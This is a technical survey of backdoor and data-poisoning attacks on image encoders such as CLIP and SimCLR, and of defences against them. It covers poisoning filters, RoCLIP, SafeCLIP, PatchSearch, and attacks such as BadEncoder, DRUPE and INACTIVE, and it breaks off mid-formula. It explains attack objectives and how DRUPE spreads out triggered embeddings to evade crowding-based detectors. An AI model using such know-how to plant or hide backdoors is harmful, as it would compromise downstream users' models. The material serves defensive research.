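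The cake pattern that Huang and colleagues recovered from a model released by OpenCLIP, an open-source project, worked on 98.92% of test images, which is suggestive but not conclusive. The search also adjusted a mask that sets how strongly the pattern covers each pixel. The mask initially covered the whole image. The search penalised large masks, but Huang and colleagues don't report how much of the image the final one covered. If it covered most of the image, a match with a cake caption would be unsurprising. The OpenCLIP model was also trained on Conceptual 12M, while the count of 798 is for CC3M. A better test would be to remove the cakes, retrain the model and repeat the search. If the pattern then stopped working, the repeated pictures must have caused it.

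### Why poison stands out in CLIP but blends in elsewhere

These results seem to contradict Li and colleagues' finding that contrastive encoders entangle poisoned images with clean ones of the target class. But the two teams studied different kinds of poison and measured different things.

One difference is the number of poisoned images relative to the neighbourhood size $k$. Suppose the example above has three poisoned points, at 20, 21 and 22. With $k=2$, the two nearest neighbours of each poisoned point are the other two, and their scores drop to between 0.5 and 1.5, below those of the clean points at the ends. With $k=3$, the third neighbour of each poisoned point is in the distant clean group. The poisoned points then score between 2.4 and 2.7, and no clean point scores above 1.5.

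Huang and colleagues saw the same effect when they raised the poisoning rate for the patch.

| Poisoning rate | Poisoned images per batch of 2,048 | AUC, $k=16$ | AUC, $k=256$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.2 | 99.86% | – |
| 1% | 20 | 100.00% | – |
| 5% | 102 | 99.87% | – |
| 10% | 205 | 63.00% | 99.99% |

Li and colleagues poisoned 1% of their images, at least ten times the rate in most of the CLIP experiments. But the rate can't be the main explanation, because the table shows that the filter still found the patch at 1% and 5%.

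The captions probably matter more. In the usual attack on CLIP, the poisoned images have little in common besides the trigger and their false captions. In image-only attacks, the poisoned images also show the target class. The clean-label attack on CLIP is the closest to an image-only attack, since it puts the patch on images whose captions already mention bananas. The filter also performed worst on this attack, at a poisoning rate of only 0.07%.

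The measurements also differ, so an encoder could give high values on both. The entanglement ratio counts poisoned neighbours of clean target images, in a collection where poison is as common as any class. The outlier score measures how isolated a poisoned image is in a random batch, where poison is usually rare.

Neither team applied its measure to the other's kind of model, so this explanation remains untested. It suggests that the CLIP filter is a poor choice for image-only training, where an isolation score could rank the dense cluster of triggered images as especially safe.

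### PatchSearch for image-only training

Tejankar and colleagues designed PatchSearch to filter data for image-only training. It tests how a suspicious part of one image affects other images. The developer trains an encoder on the suspect data and sorts the embeddings into 1,000 clusters, which replace the missing labels. Triggered images tend to fall into the same clusters.

To score an image, PatchSearch uses Grad-CAM, a method for finding the regions that most affect a network's output, to locate the square that most influenced which cluster the image was put in. It pastes this square onto 1,000 other images that are typical of their own clusters. The score is the number of these that move to the original image's cluster, which should be high if the square contains a trigger and low if it contains only something like dog fur.

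Scoring every image would be slow, so PatchSearch scores two random images per cluster, drops the quarter of the clusters with the lowest scores, and repeats until no clusters are left. On ImageNet-100 this meant scoring about 8,000 of the 127,000 images. PatchSearch then uses the 20 highest-scoring squares as examples to train a small classifier, which searches the whole dataset for images that contain something similar.

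On average, at least 96.5% of the top 20 images were poisoned. The classifier found 98% to 99% of the poison, and 48% to 60% of the images it removed were poisoned. It was far more precise than the CLIP filter, partly because poison made up 0.5% to 1% of the data.

Retraining on the cleaned data nearly eliminated the backdoor. With MoCo-v3, the number of wrongly assigned images dropped from 1,709 to 40, compared with 27 for a clean encoder. Adding i-CutMix lowered the number to 19. Clean accuracy was 70.2%, almost the same as the 70.6% before filtering.

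PatchSearch also depends on the first encoder having learned the trigger. The attack on a ResNet-18 trained with MoCo v2 was too weak for PatchSearch to detect, so Tejankar and colleagues cleaned that model's data using a MoCo-v3 encoder, which learned the trigger more readily.

PatchSearch removed about 6,000 images from clean data, more than twice as many as from any of the poisoned datasets, so a large number of removed images is not a sign of an attack. Removing them lowered accuracy slightly. Clean data has no trigger, so the top 20 squares presumably show ordinary objects, which occur in many images. The developer can look at those 20 squares, and a repeated coloured patch would be obvious.

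The method assumes that the trigger is a patch smaller than the main object. A faint pattern spread over the whole image, like CTRL's, has no single square to cut out. The defender also has to guess the patch size, but Tejankar and colleagues found that the best size was the one that made the scores vary most relative to their average.

### RoCLIP

Filtering requires two training runs. *Robust Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman, 2023) proposes RoCLIP, which trains CLIP only once and tries to keep poison from affecting the model during that run.

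One defense keeps a pool of caption embeddings, equal in number to about 2% of the dataset's image-caption pairs. In every third epoch, the loss pairs each image with the most similar caption in the pool instead of its own caption. After each batch, that batch's captions replace the oldest ones in the pool. The other epochs use the normal CLIP loss. Every epoch also randomly alters the images and text, for example by cropping images and swapping words for synonyms.

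The method will usually match a clean photograph of a deer with another deer caption from the pool, so the model still learns something useful. If an attacker has captioned a deer photograph as a truck, the method will probably match it with a deer caption too, or an unrelated one, which weakens the photograph's link with trucks. This depends on the poisoned image not yet being close to the attacker's captions, so the method has to start early in training.

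Yang and colleagues tested the defence on 1 million pairs from CC3M. Targeted poisoning worked on 15 of 16 photographs without the defence and on two with it. The success rate of a patch backdoor planted with 150 pairs fell from 78% to 0%. Linear-probe accuracy rose on nine of ten datasets, but zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet fell from 9.6% to 6.6%. Training took about 6% longer and used about 6% more memory.

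In a smaller experiment on 100,000 pairs, the random changes alone cut the patch's success from 42.3% to 0.3% and raised linear-probe accuracy on CIFAR10 from 62.1% to 72.9%. Adding the pool lowered accuracy to 67.1%. The pool clearly helped only against targeted poisoning, which still succeeded 12.5% of the time with the random changes alone. The patch was always in the top left corner, where a random crop often removes it, so the random changes may protect less well against other triggers.

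### SafeCLIP

The same three researchers then designed SafeCLIP, which Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman (2024), in *Better Safe than Sorry*, presented as a way to keep the poison out of the image-caption loss altogether. They had found that after a single epoch of normal CLIP training at a poisoning rate of 0.01%, they could no longer separate poisoned pairs from clean ones by image-caption similarity. SafeCLIP therefore has to sort the pairs before normal training begins:

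1. For five epochs, train the image encoder only on images and the text encoder only on captions. Pictures of cats gather with other cats and captions about planes with other planes, and nothing connects a cat picture with a false plane caption.
2. Make one pass over all the pairs with the CLIP loss, at about a hundredth of the normal learning rate. This roughly lines up the large groups of images and captions but is too weak to teach the false pairs.
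3. Fit two overlapping bell curves to the image-caption similarities. A pair counts as safe if it belongs to the higher curve with a probability above 90%, and as risky otherwise.
4. Continue with the CLIP loss on safe pairs only, and train on the images and captions of risky pairs separately. After each epoch, compute the similarities again and enlarge the safe set by 1% of the data.

With the single slow pass, 0.09% of the poisoned pairs ended up in the safe set, compared with 12.3% without it and 6.8% with two passes. Splitting the data is also important, because Yang and colleagues report that CleanCLIP, a repair method that uses similar losses, can strengthen a backdoor when applied to poisoned data.

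The safe set starts at only 18% of CC3M, so a short run makes little use of the links between images and captions. In a 64-epoch run on 1 million pairs, the safe set grew to 80% of the data. Five warm-up epochs add about 30% to the training time, and one adds about 17%.

In the SafeCLIP paper's tests on CC3M, SafeCLIP cut the success rate of targeted poisoning from 93.75% to 0%, and that of four kinds of backdoor from between 58% and 100% to at most 0.3%. Its average accuracy over ten datasets was slightly higher than ordinary CLIP's. RoCLIP also stopped these attacks, but its average accuracy was 8 to 10 points lower than CLIP's. That comparison is somewhat unfair, because RoCLIP trained for 24 epochs and the other models for 48.

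SafeCLIP's warm-up is contrastive training on images, so it could learn a trigger that an attacker puts only on pictures of the target class. Yang and colleagues tested this attack with up to 0.15% of the images poisoned and measured a success rate of 0%. But 0.15% is a low poisoning rate for such an attack. Saha and colleagues used 0.5% and found almost no effect at 0.05%, even without a defence. Yang and colleagues say that SafeCLIP can't reliably sort the pairs when 0.5% of them are poisoned.

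### The same attacks against all three defences

Huang and colleagues tested RoCLIP and SafeCLIP against their own attacks on CC3M. The table compares attack success rates with the rates after removing 10% of the data and retraining. All results use ResNet-50. The last row gives zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet.

| Attack | No defence | RoCLIP | SafeCLIP | Filter and retrain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
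| Patch | 100% | 0.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Same patch, clean-label | 95.0% | 0% | 19.9% | 0% |
| Photo filter | 78.7% | 14.6% | 54.5% | 9.6% |
| Slight warping | 83.8% | 13.4% | 9.4% | 0.5% |
| Faint overlaid picture | 75.9% | 51.4% | 53.6% | 0.6% |
| Targeted poisoning, one photograph | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Clean accuracy | 16.2–17.1% | 12.2–15.2% | 16.7–17.6% | 15.8–16.7% |

All three defences stop the patch, but that is little evidence that they stop other triggers. The overlaid picture still worked more than half the time against both training methods, although Yang and colleagues had measured a success rate of 0.3% or less for the same type of attack on CC3M. The poisoning rates were similar, at 0.1% and 0.15%. Huang and colleagues used template captions, which may have made the attack harder to stop, while Yang and colleagues took their captions from the training data. The 100% success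 rate for targeted poisoning is less alarming because it comes from a single photograph.

Huang and colleagues compared their own filter with other people's methods, so an independent test would be stronger evidence. Their results still suggest that filtering and modified training work well together. When they retrained on the filtered data with an extra self-supervised loss similar to those in RoCLIP and SafeCLIP, the success rate of the photo-filter attack fell from 9.6% to 0.3%, and clean accuracy rose to about 17.5%.

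Triggers in the text are a separate problem. The phrases that Yao and colleagues planted still succeeded in about 91% of searches when the model was trained with RoCLIP. The outlier filter scores only the image in each pair, and the images in Yao and colleagues' attack are ordinary pictures of boats. Huang and colleagues did not test the filter on text triggers.

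## How a released image encoder can be made malicious

Filtering the training data helps developers who train their own encoders, but not those who download one from a dishonest provider or from a third party who altered a clean copy.

### What control of the weights adds

An attacker who controls the weights can choose a loss that directly trains the behaviour he wants, put the trigger on every training image, and test the encoder before releasing it. He can also start from a clean encoder that someone else paid to train.

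*Invisible Backdoor Attack against Self-supervised Learning* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares its own attack, which alters the encoder, with several that only poison data. On CIFAR10, its attack succeeded on at least 99.99% of triggered images with SimCLR, BYOL and SimSiam. The strongest poisoning attack, Sun and colleagues' optimised trigger, succeeded on 85% to 95%.

The wider choice of targets matters more than those last few percentage points. Poisoning unlabelled images usually takes many pictures of the target class, but an attacker with the weights may need only one, and the pretraining data need not contain that class.

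Data poisoning may become somewhat closer in effectiveness to attacks that control training. *Backdooring Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning by Noisy Alignment* (2025) borrows its objective from those attacks and arranges the poisoned images so that the victim's random cropping has a similar effect.

### The three terms of BadEncoder

In BadEncoder, the attack that Jia and colleagues designed, the attacker takes a clean encoder $f$ and trains a copy of it, $f'$. He needs a trigger $e$ and a set $D$ of unlabelled images, called the shadow dataset. He also needs a set $R$ of reference inputs, which are ordinary pictures of the target, such as a photograph of a truck from the web. If $x\oplus e$ stands for the image $x$ with the trigger on it, the three terms for a single target are

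$$L_0=-\frac{1}{|D|\,|R|}\sum_{x\in D}\sum_{r\in R}\mathrm{sim}\big(f'(x\oplus e),f'(r)\big),$$

$$L_1=-\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{r\in R}\mathrm{sim}\big(f'(r),f(r)\big),$$

$$L_2=-\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\mathrm{sim}\big(f'(x),f(x)\big),$$

and training minimises $L=L_0+\lambda_1L_1+\lambda_2L_2$.

The first term moves the embeddings of triggered images towards that of the reference input. The second keeps the reference input's embedding close to the one the clean encoder gave it, and the third does the same for clean images. Each term is the negative of an average cosine similarity, so it can't fall below −1. With the default $\lambda_1=\lambda_2=1$, the total would reach its minimum of −3 only if every triggered image's embedding had the same direction as the reference input's and no clean embedding changed direction.

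Jia and colleagues left out each term in turn. They used an encoder pretrained on CIFAR10 and a classifier for STL10, a set of pictures of ten kinds of animals and vehicles. The target class was "truck". With a clean encoder, the classifier was 76.1% accurate and labelled 10.4% of triggered images as trucks.

| Term left out | Clean accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.2% | 99.7% |
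| $L_0$ | 76.5% | 9.5% |
| $L_1$ | 75.9% | 59.2% |
| $L_2$ | 50.1% | 9.1% |

Without $L_0$, nothing connects the trigger with trucks. Without $L_1$, triggered images still get features similar to those of the reference input, but the reference input's features can change so much that the classifier gives it another label. Without $L_2$, the encoder can lower $L_0$ by changing the features of ordinary images as well, which ruins it for normal use. The attack then fails too, because the less accurate classifier no longer recognises the reference input as a truck.

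A shadow dataset of about 10,000 images, a fifth of the pretraining set, was enough for a high success rate. The images don't have to resemble the original training data. When Jia and colleagues used 10,000 photographs of food, the attack still succeeded on 98.2% of STL10 images, 93.3% of traffic signs and 84.8% of house numbers. So a third party who has only the encoder's weights can carry out the attack with unrelated images.

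### Results on small encoders, an ImageNet encoder and CLIP

Jia and colleagues first attacked small encoders they had trained themselves, and then two published ones: Google's SimCLR encoder, pretrained on ImageNet, and OpenAI's CLIP. They changed only CLIP's image encoder. For each attack they used one reference input and a white square in the bottom right corner. They then built classifiers for traffic signs (GTSRB), house numbers (SVHN) and STL10.

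| Encoder | Task | Clean accuracy, before → after | Success, clean encoder | Success, backdoored encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, CIFAR10 | Traffic signs | 81.8% → 82.3% | 2.8% | 98.6% |
| | House numbers | 58.5% → 69.3% | 37.5% | 99.1% |
| | STL10 | 76.1% → 76.2% | 10.4% | 99.7% |
| Google, ImageNet | Traffic signs | 76.5% → 78.4% | 5.5% | 98.9% |
| | House numbers | 72.6% → 73.8% | 32.3% | 99.9% |
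| | STL10 | 95.7% → 95.7% | 10.2% | 100.0% |
| CLIP, trained classifier | Traffic signs | 82.4% → 82.1% | 5.4% | 99.3% |
| | House numbers | 70.6% → 70.3% | 20.8% | 100.0% |
| | STL10 | 97.1% → 96.7% | 10.0% | 99.8% |
| CLIP, zero-shot | Traffic signs | 29.8% → 29.8% | 2.0% | 99.8% |
| | House numbers | 11.7% → 11.2% | 53.6% | 100.0% |
| | STL10 | 94.6% → 92.8% | 10.1% | 100.0% |

Accuracy on clean images is almost no help in detecting a backdoor. On a dataset of house numbers, the small backdoored encoder was about 11 percentage points more accurate than the clean one. Jia and colleagues suspect that the extra training happened to improve its features for that noisy dataset.

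CLIP without a trained classifier recognizes house numbers barely better than chance and gets fewer than a third of the traffic signs right, so those two zero-shot results are weak evidence that the trigger can override a competent prediction. The STL10 result is the meaningful one, and there the attack lowered accuracy by 1.8 points.

The triggers are also easy to see, since the square covers about 10% of the small images and 5% of the large ones. Smaller squares worked for some tasks, down to 3 × 3 pixels for house numbers on the small CIFAR10 encoder, but traffic signs needed the full 10 × 10.

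One encoder can hold several backdoors. Jia and colleagues used squares of three colours in three positions as triggers to get STL10 images misclassified as "airplane", "horse" or "truck", each with a success rate above 99%. In another test, they attacked all three tasks through a single encoder, with success rates of 93.4% for traffic signs and 100% for the other two.

### Triggered embeddings crowd together

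BadEncoder pulls every triggered image towards the same place, whatever the image shows. Suppose two triggered images have embeddings $u$ and $v$, and each has a cosine similarity of at least $c$ with the embedding of the reference input, where $c$ is positive. The angle between $u$ and $v$ is then at most twice the angle whose cosine is $c$, so

$$\mathrm{sim}(u,v)\geq 2c^2-1.$$

If $c=0.99$, the embeddings of any two triggered images have a similarity of at least 0.96. The attacker therefore can't bring $L_0$ close to its minimum without making the encoder produce nearly identical embeddings for triggered images.

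Tao, Wang and colleagues (2024) measured this crowding in *Distribution Preserving Backdoor Attack in Self-supervised Learning*. For a small encoder with a BadEncoder backdoor, the average similarity between two triggered images was 0.99, compared with 0.27 between two clean ones. The triggered images also lay outside the region where clean images fall. The distance between the two groups, measured by how far one group's points would have to move to match the other's, was 14 times the distance between two random groups of clean images.

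Defenders can look for this sign even if they don't know the target, and several detectors depend on it. But the similarity has to be compared with that of clean images in the same encoder. In a CLIP model with a BadEncoder backdoor, triggered images had an average similarity of 0.89, but clean images already had 0.72.

### DRUPE spreads the embeddings out

The crowding is a side effect of BadEncoder's loss, and the backdoor can work without crowding. A triggered image only has to land on the target class's side of the classifier's boundary, which doesn't require a near-exact match to the reference input. With $c=0.8$, the bound above drops to 0.28, about the similarity between ordinary clean images.

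Tao and colleagues used this freedom in their attack, DRUPE, which changes BadEncoder's objective in two ways. First, it penalizes the distance between the triggered and clean embeddings, measured relative to the spread of the clean ones. Without that scaling, training could reduce the distance by squeezing the clean embeddings together, which would damage the encoder. Second, it spreads the triggered embeddings over a region instead of gathering them at a single point. It makes many altered copies of a few reference inputs to estimate where the target class lies, then draws each triggered image's embedding toward that of the nearest copy and pushes the triggered embeddings away from one another.

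The table gives averages over nine combinations of encoder and task. The WB attack, which Tao and colleagues adapted from supervised learning, reduces the distance to the clean images but does not reduce crowding.

| Attack | Clean accuracy | Success | Similarity, clean images | Similarity, triggered images | Distance between the groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadEncoder | 81.3% | 99.0% | 0.33 | 0.96 | 12.27 |
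| WB | 80.2% | 95.4% | 0.30 | 0.96 | 2.17 |
| DRUPE | 80.5% | 97.7% | 0.31 | 0.39 | 0.77 |

The embeddings of triggered images can be close to those of clean images and still cluster tightly together, as in the WB attack. DRUPE nearly removes both signs of a backdoor, the distance from clean images and the tight clustering, and lowers the attack success rate by little more than one percentage point.

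The loss in performance was larger on other models. CLIP with DRUPE's backdoor, used as a zero-shot classifier for STL10, labelled 91.4% of triggered images as trucks, compared with 99.5% for BadEncoder, and its clean accuracy was about two points lower. DRUPE succeeded 84% of the time on a vision transformer trained with a newer self-supervised method.

Backdoors made with DRUPE can also be detected. Triggered images that share a reference input may still resemble one another, and other detectors don't rely on crowding. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) reports a detection rate of 60% for classifiers built on DRUPE encoders, compared with 4% for the method it improves on, though the test covered only five models.

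### INACTIVE hides the trigger in the image

DRUPE still uses a visible patch. Zhang and colleagues tried replacing the patch in BadEncoder with faint triggers from earlier work, but most of them failed. Across six combinations of encoder and task, slight warping succeeded on an average of 10.9% of images, and two photo filters averaged 21.5% and 25.9%. The frequency pattern from CTRL averaged 29.3%, with a success rate of 98% in one combination and much lower rates in the other five.

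Their explanation is that contrastive training teaches an encoder to ignore the kinds of change that faint triggers make. They prove a simple version of this. Suppose an encoder is perfectly trained, so that

$$f(A_1(x))=f(A_2(x))$$

for every image $x$ and any two augmentations $A_1$ and $A_2$. If the trigger is itself one of the augmentations, a triggered image gets the same embedding as any harmlessly altered copy, and the attacker can't send it anywhere else.

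The proof is limited because it assumes a perfectly trained encoder, and an attacker who changes the weights can break that assumption. Warping is also not one of SimCLR's augmentations, but Zhang and colleagues argue that real encoders learn to ignore a wider range of small changes than those used in training. In support, they found that a model built on a SimCLR encoder had trouble distinguishing warped images from augmented ones.

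The paper's own attack, INACTIVE, trains a small network to make a different faint change to each image. The training favours changes that differ in colour from those the augmentations produce, bring the image's embedding close to that of the reference input, and leave the picture looking the same. Over the same six combinations, INACTIVE succeeded on 99.1% of triggered images, and average clean accuracy was 73.1%, compared with 73.0% for clean encoders. Its success rate was 98.7% on the ImageNet encoder and 99.95% on a classifier built on CLIP.

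INACTIVE's triggered images scored 0.96 against the originals on a standard measure of structural similarity, where 1 means identical. Images with the white patch scored 0.84.

When Zhang and colleagues removed the part of the loss that separates the trigger from the augmentations, the attack's success rate fell from 98–99.8% to 52–68%. A trigger optimised without that part still did far better than most of the ready-made ones, so overlap with the augmentations is probably only part of the reason those failed.

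INACTIVE still pulls triggered images towards the reference input, so their embeddings may crowd together somewhat, but it clearly avoids a visible patch. *DSBA* (2026) continues this work on triggers that are hard to notice.

### What the attacker has to guess

The attacker doesn't see the downstream user's data or class list, so he must guess both the task and how the finished classifier will label his reference input. For their main results, Jia and colleagues assume that the classifier labels this input correctly. They also tested three photographs of trucks as reference inputs. One gave a success rate of 99.7%, but the other two gave 11.6% and 0.2% because the classifier mislabelled them. Using all three together restored the rate to 99.2%, since one correctly labelled photograph was enough.

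Even if the attacker guesses wrong and doesn't get the label he wanted, the user can still get wrong answers. For example, if the classifier mistakes the truck in the photograph for a ship, it will probably also label other pictures containing the trigger as ships.

Guessing is fairly easy for common classes such as stop signs but much harder for a company's internal product categories. However, DRUPE can work with poor reference inputs. It still succeeded nearly 70% of the time when all three were unusual examples of the target.

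The attacker also can't control how the user trains. With a DRUPE encoder and STL10, the attack success rate fell from 96.7% to 48.6% when Tao and colleagues trained the whole network instead of only the added layers. They consider full training less likely in practice because encoders have become so large. That is reasonable for the biggest models, but not for the small ones in most of these experiments, which take little compute to train in full.

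The attacker then has to get the trigger into the input. He could print a white square and stick it on an object, although these experiments added the squares digitally. INACTIVE's trigger is different for every image, so he has to run each picture through his network before submitting it. This makes the attack better suited to an upload form than to a street camera.

Finally, the attacker needs people to use the malicious encoder. Jia and colleagues point out that their attack affects only people who get an encoder from an untrusted source. A third party must persuade users to choose the malicious copy over the original, whereas a dishonest provider already has their attention.

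The researchers made all the malicious encoders in these experiments themselves, including the altered versions of Google's and OpenAI's models. Their results show that a published encoder could contain a backdoor, but not whether anyone has released one as an attack. Huang and colleagues did find a suspicious pattern, the birthday cake, in a public OpenCLIP model, but repeated web pictures are a more likely cause than an attacker.

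A lack of user complaints would not show that an encoder is safe, and a clean scan is limited evidence. In tests by Tao and colleagues, a detector that looks for crowding missed all ten DRUPE encoders.

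## What a classifier built on the encoder inherits

If a user downloads a backdoored encoder and trains a linear probe on its embeddings of her own clean, labeled photographs, the backdoor remains. The encoder's weights stay fixed, and because none of her photographs contains the trigger, the training loss doesn't depend on how the encoder responds to it.

The probe learns from clean embeddings to divide the embedding space into regions, one per class, and labels an image by the region its embedding falls in. When an attacker adds the trigger to an image, the encoder places its embedding in the target class's region, so the probe gives it the target label, as it would for a real picture of that class. Training the probe on more clean data doesn't help, because it mostly makes the probe better at recognising that region.

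### A two-class probe in numbers

Suppose an encoder outputs three numbers per image, and the user wants to tell stop signs from speed-limit signs. Her two photographs of stop signs have the embeddings $(4,1,0)$ and $(4,1,2)$, and her two of speed-limit signs have $(0,3,0)$ and $(0,3,2)$. A two-class probe computes one score,

$$s(h)=w\cdot h+b,$$

and answers "stop sign" if it is negative and "speed-limit sign" if it is positive. The boundary that stays as far as possible from all four points has the weights $w=(-2,1,0)$ and $b=2$. Both stop signs then score −5 and both speed-limit signs score 5. The third weight is zero because the third number takes the same values in both classes.

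The table shows a new photograph of a stop sign, alone and with each of two triggers.

| Test image | Embedding | Score | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| No trigger | (3, 1, 2) | −6 + 1 + 2 = −3 | stop sign |
| Trigger A | (1, 3, 1) | −2 + 3 + 2 = 3 | speed-limit sign |
| Trigger B | (3, 1, 9) | −6 + 1 + 2 = −3 | stop sign |

If a trigger shifts the embedding by $d$, the score changes by $w\cdot d$. Trigger A shifts it by $(-2,2,-1)$, which adds 6 to the score and changes the label. Trigger B shifts it by $(0,0,7)$, more than twice as far, but does not change the score.

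### When the probe inherits the backdoor

To work, the trigger has to move the embedding in a direction that the probe uses, and far enough to cross the boundary. The directions the probe uses depend on the user's classes. If she later adds yield signs and the third number helps to recognise them, the new probe will give that number some weight, and trigger B may start to work.

To get the label he wants, the attacker also needs the target to correspond to one of the user's classes, and a shared name may not be enough. *Poison-then-Hide* (Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues, 2026) attacked digit classifiers and measured how many images of other digits the trigger switched to the target digit. The trigger switched 45.2% of them when the images were photographs of house numbers but only 1.1% when they were handwritten digits, even though the kind of model and the ten classes were the same.

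Finally, the trigger must survive whatever the user's software does to an image before the encoder receives it. Carlini and Terzis used 224 × 224 pixel images. Suppose the software produces that size by shrinking a 640 × 480 photograph until its shorter side is 224 pixels and then keeping the central square. A 16-pixel patch in the corner of the original shrinks to about 7 pixels, and the crop removes it because it cuts about 37 pixels from the left and right. A sticker on an object in the middle would remain. Position can matter even without cropping. When the poisoned training images always had the patch in the upper left corner, Carlini and Terzis measured a weaker effect for patches elsewhere on test images.

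### If the target class is missing

A probe assigns every image to one of its classes, so a triggered image gets some label even when the target class isn't among them. Li and colleagues tested this by training backdoored encoders on CIFAR10, with airplanes as the target, and classifiers on CIFAR100. They also swapped the datasets, with apples as the target. Neither target class exists in the other dataset. They call the second stage fine-tuning, but they trained only the classifier. The table gives accuracy on clean images and then on the same images with the trigger.

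| Encoder's training | CIFAR10 encoder, CIFAR100 task | CIFAR100 encoder, CIFAR10 task |
|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 30.1% → 3.9% | 53.3% → 18.1% |
| BYOL | 32.1% → 8.7% | 60.7% → 16.4% |
| MoCo | 28.3% → 4.7% | 55.7% → 14.3% |
| Supervised | 15.1% → 7.2% | 46.7% → 14.3% |

Most of the triggered images went to a single wrong class. Li and colleagues suspect that this class's region lies nearest to the old target's. The figures would be easier to interpret with a clean encoder for comparison, because the trigger alters the image and may reduce accuracy somewhat even without a backdoor.

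A test that counts only one suspected target would miss these errors.

### Why a probe can resist when zero-shot use fails

Carlini and Terzis tested their poisoned CLIP models as zero-shot classifiers and with a linear probe trained on the embeddings of 50,000 ImageNet images. In targeted poisoning, the probe misclassified the chosen photograph if and only if the zero-shot classifier did. With backdoors, the zero-shot classifier could be vulnerable when the probe was not, a difference they did not explain.

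One possible explanation is that the two classifiers use different directions. A zero-shot classifier's weights are text embeddings, while a probe's weights come from photographs. In the example above, let the text embeddings be $(1,0,0)$ for "stop sign" and $(0,0.6,0.8)$ for "speed-limit sign". Zero-shot classification then labels all five clean photographs correctly, just as the probe does. With trigger B, however, the dot products are 3 for "stop sign" and 7.8 for "speed-limit sign". Trigger B therefore fools the zero-shot classifier but not the probe. (Dividing both by the image embedding's length, to get cosine similarities, doesn't change which is larger.)

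Something similar could happen in CLIP, because the poisoned pairs pull triggered images towards captions about the target rather than photographs of it. The images could end up closest to text about the target while still lying away from its photographs. This fits Huang and colleagues' finding that poisoned images are isolated from clean ones. It also fits BadEncoder's high success rates with both kinds of classifier on CLIP, since that attack pulls triggered images towards the embedding of a photograph.

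The probe may also be harder to fool because it is a better classifier. Huang and colleagues' patch-poisoned model was 17.0% accurate on ImageNet zero-shot and 49.2% accurate with a linear probe. A trigger strong enough to override a weak prediction may fail against a more reliable one.

Neither idea fully explains why the two classifiers failed together in targeted poisoning. Perhaps an encoder that has to memorise only one photograph can move it well past both classifiers' decision boundaries, while a trigger has to work on many pictures and often moves them barely far enough.

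These explanations are still guesses, and later work doesn't seem to have settled the matter. Huang and colleagues trained linear probes for seven datasets but reported only accuracy on clean images. A direct test would be to measure both success rates on one backdoored CLIP model and check whether triggered images lie closer to the target's captions or to its photographs.

### Training the encoder as well

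Full fine-tuning changes the encoder's weights, so it can weaken the backdoor. In *Fine-Tuning Is All You Need to Mitigate Backdoor Attacks*, Sha, He and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned a BadEncoder model on clean data. One pass, about 14 seconds of GPU time, brought the attack's success rate close to the 10% expected by chance. Other attacks survived better, with the success rates listed below.

| Attack | Task | Encoder frozen | Encoder fine-tuned |
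|---|---|---|---|
| BadEncoder (Sha and colleagues) | STL10 | 99.8% | 12.7% |
| DRUPE (Tao and colleagues) | STL10 | 96.7% | 48.6% |
| Patch poisoning, MoCo-v3 (Tejankar and colleagues) | ImageNet-100 | 34.5% | 13.9% |

The learning rate probably contributes to such differences. Sha and colleagues used the same rate as in pretraining and found that high rates help to remove a backdoor, while low ones preserve accuracy. A user who fine-tunes at a low rate to keep good features may therefore keep the backdoor too. Fine-tuning worked less well in their tests on ordinary classifiers trained with labels. With one BadNets model, 100 passes of normal fine-tuning still left an attack success rate of 22.1%. A schedule that repeatedly raised and lowered the learning rate cut it to 9.6% within three passes.

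Fine-tuning can also strengthen a backdoor. In Jin and colleagues' attack, the attacker prepares the encoder for the kind of task he expects and suppresses the trigger's effect before release. Fine-tuning on clean data then restores that effect. In a test on aerial photographs with "parking lot" as the target, fine-tuning a ResNet-50 raised the attack's success rate from 0.01% to 87.1%.

The first figure is less impressive than it looks because the model couldn't yet do the task, even without the trigger. Its accuracy on aerial photographs before fine-tuning was 2.1%, about chance for 45 classes. The second figure is more serious because the trigger still worked after the user had trained the whole model on clean data.

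The attack was weaker on CLIP and on DINOv2, a self-supervised encoder, than on this ResNet-50, which had learned from labelled images. When the attacker prepared for one set of aerial photographs and the user fine-tuned on another, the trigger switched 48.9% of images from other classes to the target with CLIP and 39.7% with DINOv2, compared with 87.5% with ResNet-50. The attack can also work when the user doesn't update every weight. In a single run with LoRA, which trains small added matrices, it succeeded on 55.0% of images although only 2.5% of the parameters changed.

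### Image search and segmentation

Image search usually has no trained classifier between the encoder and the result, so any change to an embedding directly affects the ranking. The text triggers that Yao and colleagues planted affected rankings this way.

Carlini and Terzis's similarity measurements suggest that searching with a triggered image would tend to return other triggered pictures, if the collection contains any. If clean similarities follow the normal curve they fitted, fewer than one random clean picture in a million would match a query as closely as two triggered pictures match each other on average. This is an inference from average similarities, not a measured search result, and a real collection may also contain clean pictures that closely match the query.

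A segmentation model labels every pixel, so it needs features for each part of the image instead of one embedding for the whole. A trigger patch might change only the labels around it, or it might change labels across the image if the network mixes information between positions. Segmentation models often also use features from earlier layers, where Li and colleagues found the trigger's effect to be weaker. But Li and colleagues tested whole-image classification, as did Jia and colleagues with BadEncoder, so their success rates don't show how well the attacks would work on segmentation. A segmentation test should count how many pixels outside the patch change to the target class.

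### What a downstream user should test

Accuracy on clean test data does not show whether a classifier responds to a trigger, because no image in the test set contains one. Two classifiers that make the same predictions on clean images can still differ on every triggered image. A larger clean test set gives a more precise estimate of clean accuracy but does not test for the trigger. Huang and colleagues' patch-poisoned model had an average linear-probe accuracy of 57.9% over seven datasets, and the model they retrained on filtered data had 57.7%, although only the poisoned model responded to the trigger in zero-shot use.

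The classifier's confidence also does little to reveal triggered images. Li and colleagues found that the classifier was about as confident on triggered images as on clean images of the target class, and that its confidence varied less on the triggered images.

The user therefore has to add possible triggers to her own test images and see what changes. The ordinary attack success rate can mislead here, because it may include images that belong to the target class or that the model already mislabels as the target. Jin and colleagues also report a flip rate, which leaves these out. If $y_i$ is the true class of image $x_i$, $t$ the target, $h$ the classifier and $x_i\oplus e$ the image with the trigger, the flip rate is

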